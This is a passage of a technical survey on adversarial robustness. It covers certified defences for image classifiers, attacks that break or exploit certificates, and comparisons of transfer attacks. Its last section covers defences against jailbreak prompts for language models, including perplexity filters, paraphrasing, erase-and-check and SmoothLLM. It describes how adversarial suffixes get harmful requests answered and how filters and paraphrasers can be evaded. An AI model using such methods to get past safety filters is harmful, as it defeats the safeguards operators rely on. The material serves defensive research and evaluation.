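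The size of that gap depends on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture at 8/255. The one trained for certification had 35.84% certified accuracy and 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The adversarially trained one is probably more robust, with 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN couldn't verify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each.

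### Lipschitz networks

A Lipschitz network comes with a known limit on how fast its scores can change. Let m be the margin between the winning score and another label's score, and let L be the most that this difference can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. An attacker needs to travel at least

R = m/L

to close the margin. The certified radius is the smallest such R over all the other labels.

Suppose the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.3 for "dog" and 0.4 for "frog", and the vector of scores never moves further than the input does. One score can rise while another falls, so the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the distance the input moves. The radius is 0.8/√2 = 0.57 against "dog" and 1.7/√2 = 1.20 against "frog". The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.57, and computing it takes only one run of the network.

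The margin m indicates little about robustness unless L is also known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 started with a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same image. The paper also shows that the smoothing radius has the form m/L, with L set by the noise level.

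Multiplying the layers' limits gives an upper bound on L for the whole network. If each of twenty layers can double a distance, the bound is about a million, and the certified radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore keep every layer's limit at 1. Dividing a weight matrix by its largest stretch factor achieves this, but the matrix may then shrink distances in all other directions, which reduces the margins from layer to layer. Orthogonal matrices avoid this shrinkage because they rotate or reflect without changing any length.

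Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get orthogonal matrices. A trainer can penalise departures from orthogonality, though the weights then end up only nearly orthogonal. A formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ) can turn any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one. Or the optimiser can take only steps that lead from one orthogonal matrix to another, as in *LipNeXt*. That network also replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of parts of its internal image and uses the absolute value as its nonlinearity, since neither operation can increase a distance.

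Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Training for certificates, and a puzzle

Ordinary networks have interval bounds too loose to certify much, so Gowal and colleagues train on the bounds themselves. They give the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest, and compute the usual loss on these worst-case scores ẑ:

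κ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L(ẑ, y)

In the worked example at ε = 1, the clean loss is 0.11 and the worst-case loss, with scores of 7 and 8.8, is 1.95. Training starts with ε = 0 and κ = 1, then gradually raises ε and lowers κ. This training keeps the network's intervals narrow, but it also restricts what the network can learn and reduces clean accuracy.

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds penalise fewer perturbations that can't happen. On an ordinary MNIST network, CROWN certified more images than IBP did, yet networks trained with IBP often had higher certified accuracy than those trained with CROWN. The likely reason is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) explains that the loss computed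 from tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly and has many poor local minima, which makes it hard to find a good solution by gradient descent.

Recent methods no longer use a valid bound during training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss. SABR computes intervals over a small box around a PGD example instead of the whole budget. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT replaces the PGD loss with a term that trains the network's outputs on perturbed images to match an adversarially trained teacher's outputs on clean ones. Lowering the weight on the interval loss at first raises both clean and certified accuracy, but lowering it too far makes certified accuracy fall sharply. The final guarantee still holds because a verifier computes valid bounds after training.

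### Certified accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm

The table compares certified networks with adversarially trained ones at the same budget. The last two columns are for Melis and colleagues' seven-layer teachers. These have the same architecture as every certified network here except SortNet, which has a specialised Lipschitz design. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 images.

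| Dataset and budget | Certified network | Clean | Certified | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 88.67% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 73.55% | 41.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | 73.55% | 41.99% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% | 46.78% | 33.16% |

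At 8/255, AD-CERT provides proofs of robustness but loses about 20 points of clean accuracy and six points of robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% robust accuracy, but it uses a much larger network and far more data.

The MTL-IBP figure comes from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), who retuned several older methods and found that progress at 8/255 has stalled. Well-tuned plain IBP certifies 35.35%, half a point less than AD-CERT. They note that researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images, and they did the same to keep their results comparable. Tuning on separate images gave worse results, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

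Full ImageNet is much harder to certify. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues certified 6.13% of ImageNet images, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Adversarial training reaches 59.68% empirical robust accuracy on RobustBench at a budget four times as large.

### Certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm

Lipschitz networks have grown much larger. The CIFAR-10 network below has 512 million weights and was trained on generated images as well as real ones. The ImageNet networks have two billion weights, with a separate network for each radius.

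| *LipNeXt* network | Clean | Radius | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.28 | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, small radius | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, large radius | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

The clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is one percentage point below that of RobustBench's best ℓ∞ model, but the radii are tiny. A perturbation of size 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about two-thirds of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

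Smoothing does better on ImageNet, where Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1 with a classifier trained on far more data. *LipNeXt* may have room to improve, since making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-class subset, though adding layers beyond 64 did not help.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers changes within one budget in one norm. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) evaded two certified MNIST classifiers by generating digits from scratch instead of altering existing ones. The stronger classifier had certificates for 94.2% of the test set at ε = 0.1, but these don't cover an image that isn't near any test image.

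A certificate, whether from smoothing or from bounds, also doesn't show that the answer is right. Researchers leave certified mistakes out of certified accuracy, but an operator can't filter them out without knowing the true labels. At 8/255, AD-CERT misclassifies 46% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

#### Certified wrong answers

An attacker can exploit this. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched for perturbations that push an image deep into the region of a wrong label, where the defence certifies the wrong answer. Their Shadow Attack drops the usual limit on perturbation size. It instead penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large overall changes in colour and differences between the colour channels, so the result looks like soft shading.

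The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 networks trained with a combination of CROWN and IBP. At 8/255, the smaller networks correctly classified and certified 28% of natural images on average, and misclassified and certified 33% of attacked ones. The theorem still holds, because the original image lies outside the certified region. But an operator who accepted only certified inputs would have let through successful attacks at a higher rate than correctly classified natural images. The attack used the target's weights, so the test did not measure whether such perturbations transfer from a surrogate.

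Certificates can also help an attacker. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, no perturbation smaller than that will change the model's prediction, so the attacker doesn't need to search there. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses an attack that skips that region, and it reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. Operators have good reason to keep the radius private, as they might with confidence scores.

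#### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that attackers can exploit rounding errors to invalidate certificates. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measured this effect in three Lipschitz image classifiers. With normally trained weights, false certificates appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, a PGD search found none.

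The result changed when an adversary supplied the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of the 9,549 certified images had an adversarial example within the certified distance. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, the search refuted 7.9% of certificates. Murray's certifier adds a bound on the rounding error and rejects all of these. Operators who download a model and trust its certificates are most at risk.

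Errors in the certifier itself may be more common. Brau and colleagues note that a popular method for estimating a matrix's largest stretch factor approaches the true value from below. Stopping the method early makes L too small and every radius too large.

### Transferred perturbations

Researchers usually test interval-trained and Lipschitz networks with white-box attacks, and apparently no one has published a test of either kind against perturbations made on a surrogate. In the closest work, Croce and colleagues compared RobustBench models, which have no certificates. Robust targets were about equally vulnerable to perturbations from any other robust model, and slightly less vulnerable to perturbations from ordinary models.

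No transferred perturbation of up to 8/255 can push AD-CERT's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set below 35.84%, however good the surrogate. The certificate doesn't cover the 16/255 perturbations common in transfer research. A Lipschitz network might still be fairly robust to them, because its gradients can't be large, which limits the damage in the linear account of transfer. But its margins are small too, so only an experiment could show how robust it is.

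## The defences compared under the same transferred perturbations

Most tests of defences use different surrogate models, images and perturbation budgets, so their results are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues ran their transfer attacks against five defences on the same 1,000 ImageNet-type images, all with a budget of 16/255. The best defence depends on the attack. The success rates include mistakes the models would have made without the attack.

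### Five defences at 16/255

The adversarially trained network comes from *Fast is better than free*, which trains on examples made with a single FGSM step from a random start. The smoothed classifier uses Cohen and colleagues' method, and the other three defences are the purifiers DiffPure, HGD and NRP. The table shows attack success rates for perturbations made on a ResNet-50 that was first fine-tuned with DRA.

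| Attack | Adversarial training | Smoothing | DiffPure | HGD | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 39.7% | 26.2% | 8.7% | 5.9% | 42.3% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 40.6% | 27.4% | 13.3% | 17.9% | 58.5% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 41.2% | 44.3% | 86.7% | 81.6% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 69.4% | 88.9% | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 85.7% | 75.3% | 93.2% | 86.4% |

Adversarial training does best under OPS and DRA, though it does poorly under the first two attacks. A tester who used only those two would choose DiffPure or HGD, which fail on 88.9% and 98.1% of the images under OPS.

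An attack's success against ordinary networks is a poor guide to its success against defended ones. LTP, which trains a generator to make the perturbations, fooled VGG-16 99.8% of the time but succeeded only 41.1% of the time against adversarial training, 29.4% against smoothing and 26.0% against DiffPure. Adding Dong and colleagues' blurred gradients to the momentum attack left its success rate on VGG-16 at 57.9% but raised it from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure. Blurred perturbations presumably survive DiffPure's noise better than fine ones.

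NRP does badly even against iterative FGSM, which fooled an undefended VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time. When the attack used VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 alongside ResNet-50, its success rate against NRP rose to 93.8%, compared with 63.0% against HGD and between 32% and 68% against four ordinary vision transformers. A possible explanation is that the classifier behind NRP was one of the four surrogates, so the attacker computed the perturbations using that same classifier without its defence.

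The comparison omits feature squeezing, PubDef and networks with deterministic certificates. The ResPA test of bit-depth reduction used the same perturbation budget but a different surrogate, Inception v3, so its figures don't belong in this ranking.

### How much of the success rate comes from the attack

Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the target model mislabels the perturbed image. An attack that left the images unchanged would therefore have a 38% success rate against a network that misclassifies 38 of 100 unaltered images. Wang and colleagues report neither the clean accuracy of the defended models nor the budget of the adversarial training.

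The weakest attack on each defence gives a rough ceiling for its ordinary errors, because even a useless perturbation leaves those in place. Across all the untargeted attacks, the lowest success rate was 38.4% for adversarial training, 26.2% for smoothing, just over 8% for DiffPure, 15.3% for NRP and 1.4% for HGD. Let e be the share of ordinary errors and s the success rate. If images that were wrong before the attack stay wrong, the attack has spoiled this share of the correct answers:

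(s − e)/(1 − e)

For adversarial training under OPS, this is (0.609 − 0.384)/(1 − 0.384), or 37%. The real e may be lower than the ceiling, which would make the result larger, so the figures below are minimums.

| Attack | Adversarial training | Smoothing | DiffPure | HGD | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 4% | 2% | 5% | 17% | 51% |
| MEF | 15% | 20% | 39% | 87% | 78% |
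| OPS | 37% | 59% | 88% | 98% | 91% |
| DRA | 53% | 81% | 73% | 93% | 84% |

Nearly all of the 40.6% for adversarial training under the momentum attack could be errors the model would make without the attack. Minimums can't rank defences that are close together, but under DRA, on the same assumption, adversarial training clearly did best, losing at most 70.8% of its correct answers while each of the others lost at least 73%.

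An operator also cares about the images a model misclassifies without any attack. Under the momentum attack, DiffPure still classifies 86.7% of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained network classifies only 59.4% correctly. An operator who expects only a few careless attackers could reasonably prefer DiffPure, if its running cost is acceptable.

The network's training budget is unknown, but if it was close to the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, the perturbations in this test were far larger than those the network had learned to handle. Smoothing's guarantee covers even smaller perturbations. These results therefore show how the defences fail beyond their intended range, but they don't contradict what Cohen and colleagues proved.

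### Forcing a chosen label

Ordinary errors hardly affect the results for targeted attacks, because a wrong prediction among 1,000 labels will rarely be the attacker's chosen label. Excluding OPS, no targeted attack made the adversarially trained network or the smoothed classifier output the chosen label more than 0.4% of the time. The highest rate against DiffPure was 2.9%. Rates against NRP stayed below 4%, except for one ensemble attack that reached 18.1%.

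HGD, by contrast, gives little protection even against an attacker who wants one particular wrong label. L2T forced the chosen label on HGD 86.8% of the time, compared with 80.5% on an undefended VGG-16. A generator called M3D succeeded against HGD 80.2% of the time.

The targeted-attack figures for OPS look wrong. OPS forced the chosen label only 19.7% of the time on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT, yet the table lists 45.2% against adversarial training, 36.3% against smoothing, 39.1% against DiffPure and 70.0% against HGD. Wang and colleagues themselves say that all the targeted attacks had limited effect on the defences. These four figures are close to those for SSM, an older attack, in the *untargeted* test (46.0%, 36.5%, 35.0% and 72.9%). Perhaps these entries count every wrong label instead of only the chosen one. Until someone repeats the test, the OPS row is not evidence that targeted attacks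 get past these defences.

### Surrogates with a defence of their own

Wang and colleagues made most of their perturbations on ordinary networks, but an attacker who suspects a defence can use a defended surrogate instead. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) measured how much that helps. Their study, a short version of which appeared at the AAMAS 2026 conference on multi-agent systems, covers nine attacks and 181 models, with 18 models used as surrogates and the rest as targets. They took all the defended models from RobustBench and used its perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

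The table gives the targets' average error over the nine attacks and their error without an attack, which is missing from Wang and colleagues' results.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Error of ordinary targets | Error of defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 25.3% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | No attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
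| ImageNet | Ordinary | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 31.3% | 32.3% |

Attacks made with ordinary surrogates added an average of 2.5 points of error to defended CIFAR-10 targets, and 8.1 when the surrogates were defended. These averages include some very weak attacks. VNI-FGSM, which combines momentum with gradients from neighbouring points, added 3.4 points with ordinary surrogates and 17.2 with a defended one. If the study had used only ordinary surrogates, as most tests of transfer attacks do, the strongest attack on defended CIFAR-10 models would have been OPS, which added 4.6 points.

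The surrogate didn't need the same defence as the target. But RobustBench excludes most input filters and randomised defences, so the defences differed mainly in how the models were adversarially trained. The study doesn't show, for instance, that an adversarially trained surrogate helps against DiffPure.

The surrogate's robustness also seemed to matter little. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten CIFAR-10 models, ranging from the least robust to the most, and used each as a surrogate to attack all the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.5 when there is no relationship, or one near zero when there is a moderate relationship.

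Only the LGV attack broke this pattern, raising the error of ordinary targets to 95.5% with examples made on the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate. LGV keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this erases the adversarial training.

The study also provides a useful check on OPS. It found that Admix, an older attack, added slightly more error than OPS on ordinary ImageNet networks (46.9 points against 43.7), whereas in Wang and colleagues' tests OPS fooled ViT 90.6% of the time and Admix only 32.5%. The budgets and surrogates differ, so both results may be right, but a ranking of defences based on OPS alone might not hold under other attacks. Adversarial training's lead under DRA makes the overall comparison a little more reliable.

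### Whether to conceal a defence

If attackers do better by matching the target, a defender might gain by not telling them what to match. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game. The defender deploys an ordinary or a defended model, the attacker picks an ordinary or a defended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs are:

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
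|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to choose one model and announce it will choose the defended model, which leads to 36.41% error. An ordinary model leads to 58.16% error, because the attacker will match it.

Now suppose the defender keeps the choice secret and deploys the ordinary model with probability q. The expected error is

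30.01 + 28.15q against an ordinary surrogate, and 36.41 − 1.57q against a defended one

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher error. The defender therefore sets q to 21.5%, where both surrogates give an error of 36.07%. The attacker's best strategy is to use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time. Neither side can then do better by changing its probabilities, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

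So secrecy helped the defender by 0.34 percentage points. It didn't help against the same attack on CIFAR-10, because the defended model is the better choice against either surrogate. Across the nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

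Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can be at odds with security, but the game supports only the narrower claim that the outcome of the draw has to stay secret. A defender could publish the odds, 21.5% to 78.5%, and lose nothing, since the attacker's best result against them is still 36.07%. The transparent defender does worse in their comparison because it must pick one model permanently. Few operators would want to run an undefended model a fifth of the time for an improvement of a third of a percentage point.

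Concealment could help more against attackers who don't reason this way. An attacker who wrongly assumes that the target is ordinary, and so uses an ordinary surrogate, causes 30.01% error instead of 36.41%. The defender keeps this gain of 6.4 percentage points only until the attacker tries a second surrogate.

### Estimating the risk in advance

No tester can try every surrogate that an attacker might use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes choosing a few that vary as widely as possible in their similarity to the target, measured with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same inputs through two networks and records which pairs of inputs produce similar activations in each. The score is close to 1 if the same pairs are similar in both networks, and close to 0 if the two sets of similarities have nothing in common.

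The procedure goes like this:

1. Compute the CKA score between the target and each candidate surrogate.
2. Take at least one surrogate with a score above about 0.55 and at least one below about 0.35. Use more than two in all, and preferably five or more.
3. Make perturbations on each surrogate and measure how often they fool the target.
4. Fit a regression to these results to estimate the risk from surrogates that nobody tested.

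Similar surrogates are included because they should share more of the target's weaknesses, and dissimilar ones because two surrogates that resemble each other may expose only the same weaknesses. The similarity thresholds draw on *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which found that most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. It also found that larger or more complex targets were easier to fool with transferred perturbations.

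Cox and Bunzel report no experiments and don't specify the regression, so the accuracy of its estimates is still unknown. The scores cover a narrow range, which makes it harder to estimate how results vary with them. Cox and Bunzel also don't say whether the surrogates should have a defence, although Fenaux and colleagues found that giving them one can multiply an attack's effect several times. A regression predicts the typical result for a given similarity, but an attacker can look for a surrogate that does unusually well.

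### Thirteen defences that failed

A defence can pass a transfer test and still have almost no robustness, however well the tester chooses the surrogates. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks that got past all thirteen defences it examined from leading machine learning conferences. Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, but the successful attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler.

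One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output keeps jumping and the gradient is valid only over a very small distance. The designers cited results from transfer attacks as evidence of robustness and called perturbations from an independently trained copy the strongest black-box attack. They reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at every step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that the defence had removed the robustness adversarial training normally provides.

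An independently trained copy of a model is a weaker surrogate than the shared architecture suggests. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights can differ greatly internally, and a perturbation often has to be much larger to fool both than to fool one. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. Newer attacks exceed that estimate on undefended targets, but it still holds for many defended ones, as Fenaux and colleagues' results show.

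Two other cases resemble the early tests of feature squeezing and HGD, in which the attacker ignored the defence:

- The robust sparse Fourier transform compresses an image before classifying it. Its designers made adversarial examples on the bare classifier and found that compression repaired them. They claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the compression and the classifier together, and it needed a median of 14.8 changed pixels, about the same as with no defence.
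- Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the model's answers. It scored 63.4% on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who ignored the blending, and about 57% against the designers' adaptive attack. That attack averaged several finished perturbations, each of which had failed. When Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack and averaged the gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same network without the defence had 42.5%.

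Pang and colleagues' diversity training, ADP, was one of the thirteen defences, and mostly simple changes to the attack were enough to break it. Its reported accuracy was 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced that to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of ten reduced it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

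Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed around it. AutoAttack is still worth running, but a good score under it isn't enough to show that a defence with unusual components is robust.

### A test procedure

These results suggest how to test a defence against transferred perturbations:

1. *Measure clean accuracy on the same images.* Report it next to the accuracy under attack, along with the share of originally correct answers that the attack changed. Otherwise nobody can tell a successful attack from an inaccurate model.
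2. *Use several surrogates, including defended ones.* Fenaux and colleagues urge researchers to do this for new attacks and new defences alike. At least one surrogate should have the same training recipe as the target. If the defence is an added component, the model without it should be another, since that exposed the neural ODE block on RobustBench.
3. *Choose attacks designed to transfer.* Plain iterative FGSM makes almost anything look robust. The set should include smooth perturbations as well as fine ones, because purifiers handle the two so differently.
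4. *Save the perturbed images as ordinary image files before submitting them.* Wang and colleagues point out that many studies skip this and test on unrounded numbers, which a real attacker usually can't submit.
5. *Take the worst case for each image.* Count an image as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under every combination of surrogate and attack. If two attacks each leave 70% accuracy, an attacker who can try both leaves 70% if they fool the same images but only 40% if they fool different ones. PubDef's evaluation, which took the worst single combination over the whole test set, would have given 70% in both cases.
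6. *Run white-box and adaptive attacks too.* They should go through the whole defence, with enough steps and restarts that adding more makes no difference. If a transfer attack does better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is at fault.
7. *Raise the budget until accuracy collapses.* One of the thirteen defences, an ensemble built on error-correcting codes, still had nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey. Its designers argued that accuracy dropped rapidly to near zero as the budget grew, and took this as evidence of real robustness. But the drop stopped far short of zero, which meant that the attack was broken. A working one cut accuracy at 8/255 from 57% to under 5%.

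When a defence is random, counting the worst result for each image can overstate the effect of an attack. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that misread an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time purely because of random sampling. At a 10% error rate, such a model will misread 88% of unaltered images at least once in 20 tries, so the tester should also submit each clean image 20 times and compare the results. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by submitting one image repeatedly until the model gets it wrong.

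## The same defences in language and vision-language models

A perturbation budget works for images because a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same. Text has no such budget, because adding the one word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve the meaning. Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't make a change as slight as raising a pixel by 1/255 and can only swap one token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit) for another. The harm is usually an output that the operator wanted the model to withhold, not a wrong label. Transfer is still a concern, because inputs optimised on open models have sometimes worked on closed ones.

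Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that nobody checks most prompts, so attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. They propose limiting the attacker's computation rather than the size of the changes. At the time, attacks on language models took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. This made weak defences look better than they would have on images, and Jain and colleagues warn that better ways of optimising text could end this advantage.

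In these studies, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. It means little unless compared with the share the model answers without an attack.

### Adversarial training on prompts and activations

The min-max objective requires a new attack on every batch. Ten gradient steps are enough to attack images, but finding a single adversarial prompt could take hours on several graphics processors. Jain and colleagues therefore used human-written harmful prompts in a fifth of the training steps, with a refusal as the correct response.

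Continuing to train the Alpaca model this way reduced the share of harmful requests it answered from 95% to 89% without an attack, but only from 96% to 95% with one. The training had not included the kind of input the attacker used. Image models fine-tuned on coloured masks had a similar problem with new colours. Training on refusals alone soon made Alpaca refuse harmless requests too. When the training also penalised harmful answers, Alpaca repeated the same word over and over.

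A trainer can avoid the slow search over text by perturbing the model's activations, the numbers it computes inside its layers:

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(h + δ), r), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here h stands for the activations at some layer, f_θ for the rest of the model and r for the response the trainer wants. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. Jain and colleagues mention a 2019 method that perturbed word embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, to improve performance rather than robustness.

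Nobody knows which sentences produce activations within ε of a given set. Changing one word may move the activations by much more than ε, so a model that withstands perturbations within ε still needs testing against adversarial text.

### Perplexity filters, paraphrase and retokenisation

Early adversarial prompts contained strings of gibberish, which a filter can detect by their perplexity. This is a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text of n tokens:

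log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

If an ordinary request of 30 tokens has a log perplexity of 3, and the attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish with a log perplexity of 9, the average over the whole prompt is only 5.4. A filter that checks short windows separately measures the full 9 in the gibberish.

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of unattacked harmful prompts. The windowed filter caught every attacked prompt on all five models they tested. It also flagged 9% of ordinary prompts on average, and 16% on one model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the low false-positive rate of perplexity filters appealing, but these figures don't show a low rate. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject one in ten harmless prompts, and suggest passing flagged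 prompts to another defence.

The filter did fairly well against attackers who knew about it. The best attack that also tried to keep perplexity low succeeded 52% of the time on the unfiltered model, and only 32% of its prompts got past the filter. But *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) notes that newer attacks produce natural-looking text that passes such filters. The denoiser HGD failed similarly when attackers switched from fine noise to smoother perturbations.

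Paraphrasing is closer to purification, because a second language model rewrites the prompt, ideally keeping the request and losing the adversarial string. Retokenisation is milder. It splits some tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", in case the attack depends on an exact sequence of tokens. Unlike reducing an image's bit depth, it discards no information. The table shows the attack success rates reported by Jain and colleagues.

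| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Attack, retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested |
| Falcon | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% |

With paraphrasing, Vicuna and Guanaco answered harmful requests about as often as they did without an attack. Paraphrasing could do little for Alpaca, which answered nearly all such requests even without an attack. It also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by 10% to 15%. Retokenisation stopped fewer attacks and lowered Vicuna's score on the same quality test by about seven points.

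An attacker with access to the paraphraser can attack it too. Jain and colleagues got one open model, used as a paraphraser, to return a ten-token adversarial string unchanged. They left open whether such an attack would transfer to a paraphraser the attacker can't see. These were all small models from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the filters would work on current systems.

### What erase-and-check proves

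Kumar and colleagues offer a guarantee against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt. Their method, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter, a classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker appended at most d tokens to a harmful prompt P, one of the versions is exactly P. So if the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt as well. Over any set of harmful prompts,

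share flagged after the attack ≥ share the filter flags without an attack

The proof holds however the attacker chose the tokens, so it covers strings optimised on any surrogate. The operator can measure the certified accuracy by testing the filter on only ordinary harmful prompts. A filter built from Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 such prompts, and DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, detected all 120 held out for testing. Without the erasing, an attacker needed only 12 added tokens to cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

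The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, and it doesn't help if the filter misses the original request. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested DistilBERT on prompts from the same collection, so its 100% result may not hold for other kinds of requests.

Checking more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of versions, and its errors were independent, it would reject 2% of harmless prompts after 20 checks and 63% after 1,000. Real errors are correlated because the versions overlap. In tests, the procedure accepted 97% to 98% of safe prompts when it erased up to 20 tokens from the end. ChatGPT wrote those prompts, however, and real users' requests may be harder to classify.

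Kumar and colleagues extend the method to tokens inserted in the middle of a prompt, which requires erasing each possible block in turn. With DistilBERT, this took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the added tokens can be scattered anywhere, the number of versions to check grows exponentially with d, and allowing for six tokens took 28 seconds. Checking a random 30% of the versions still detected over 90% of the attacked prompts in the suffix test, but without the guarantee.

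### What SmoothLLM proves

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomised smoothing to prompts. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge decides which responses are harmful, and the system returns a response that agrees with the majority.

Let α be the probability that the model gives a harmless response to one altered copy. The probability that the system does so is then

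Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t), over all t from N/2 to N

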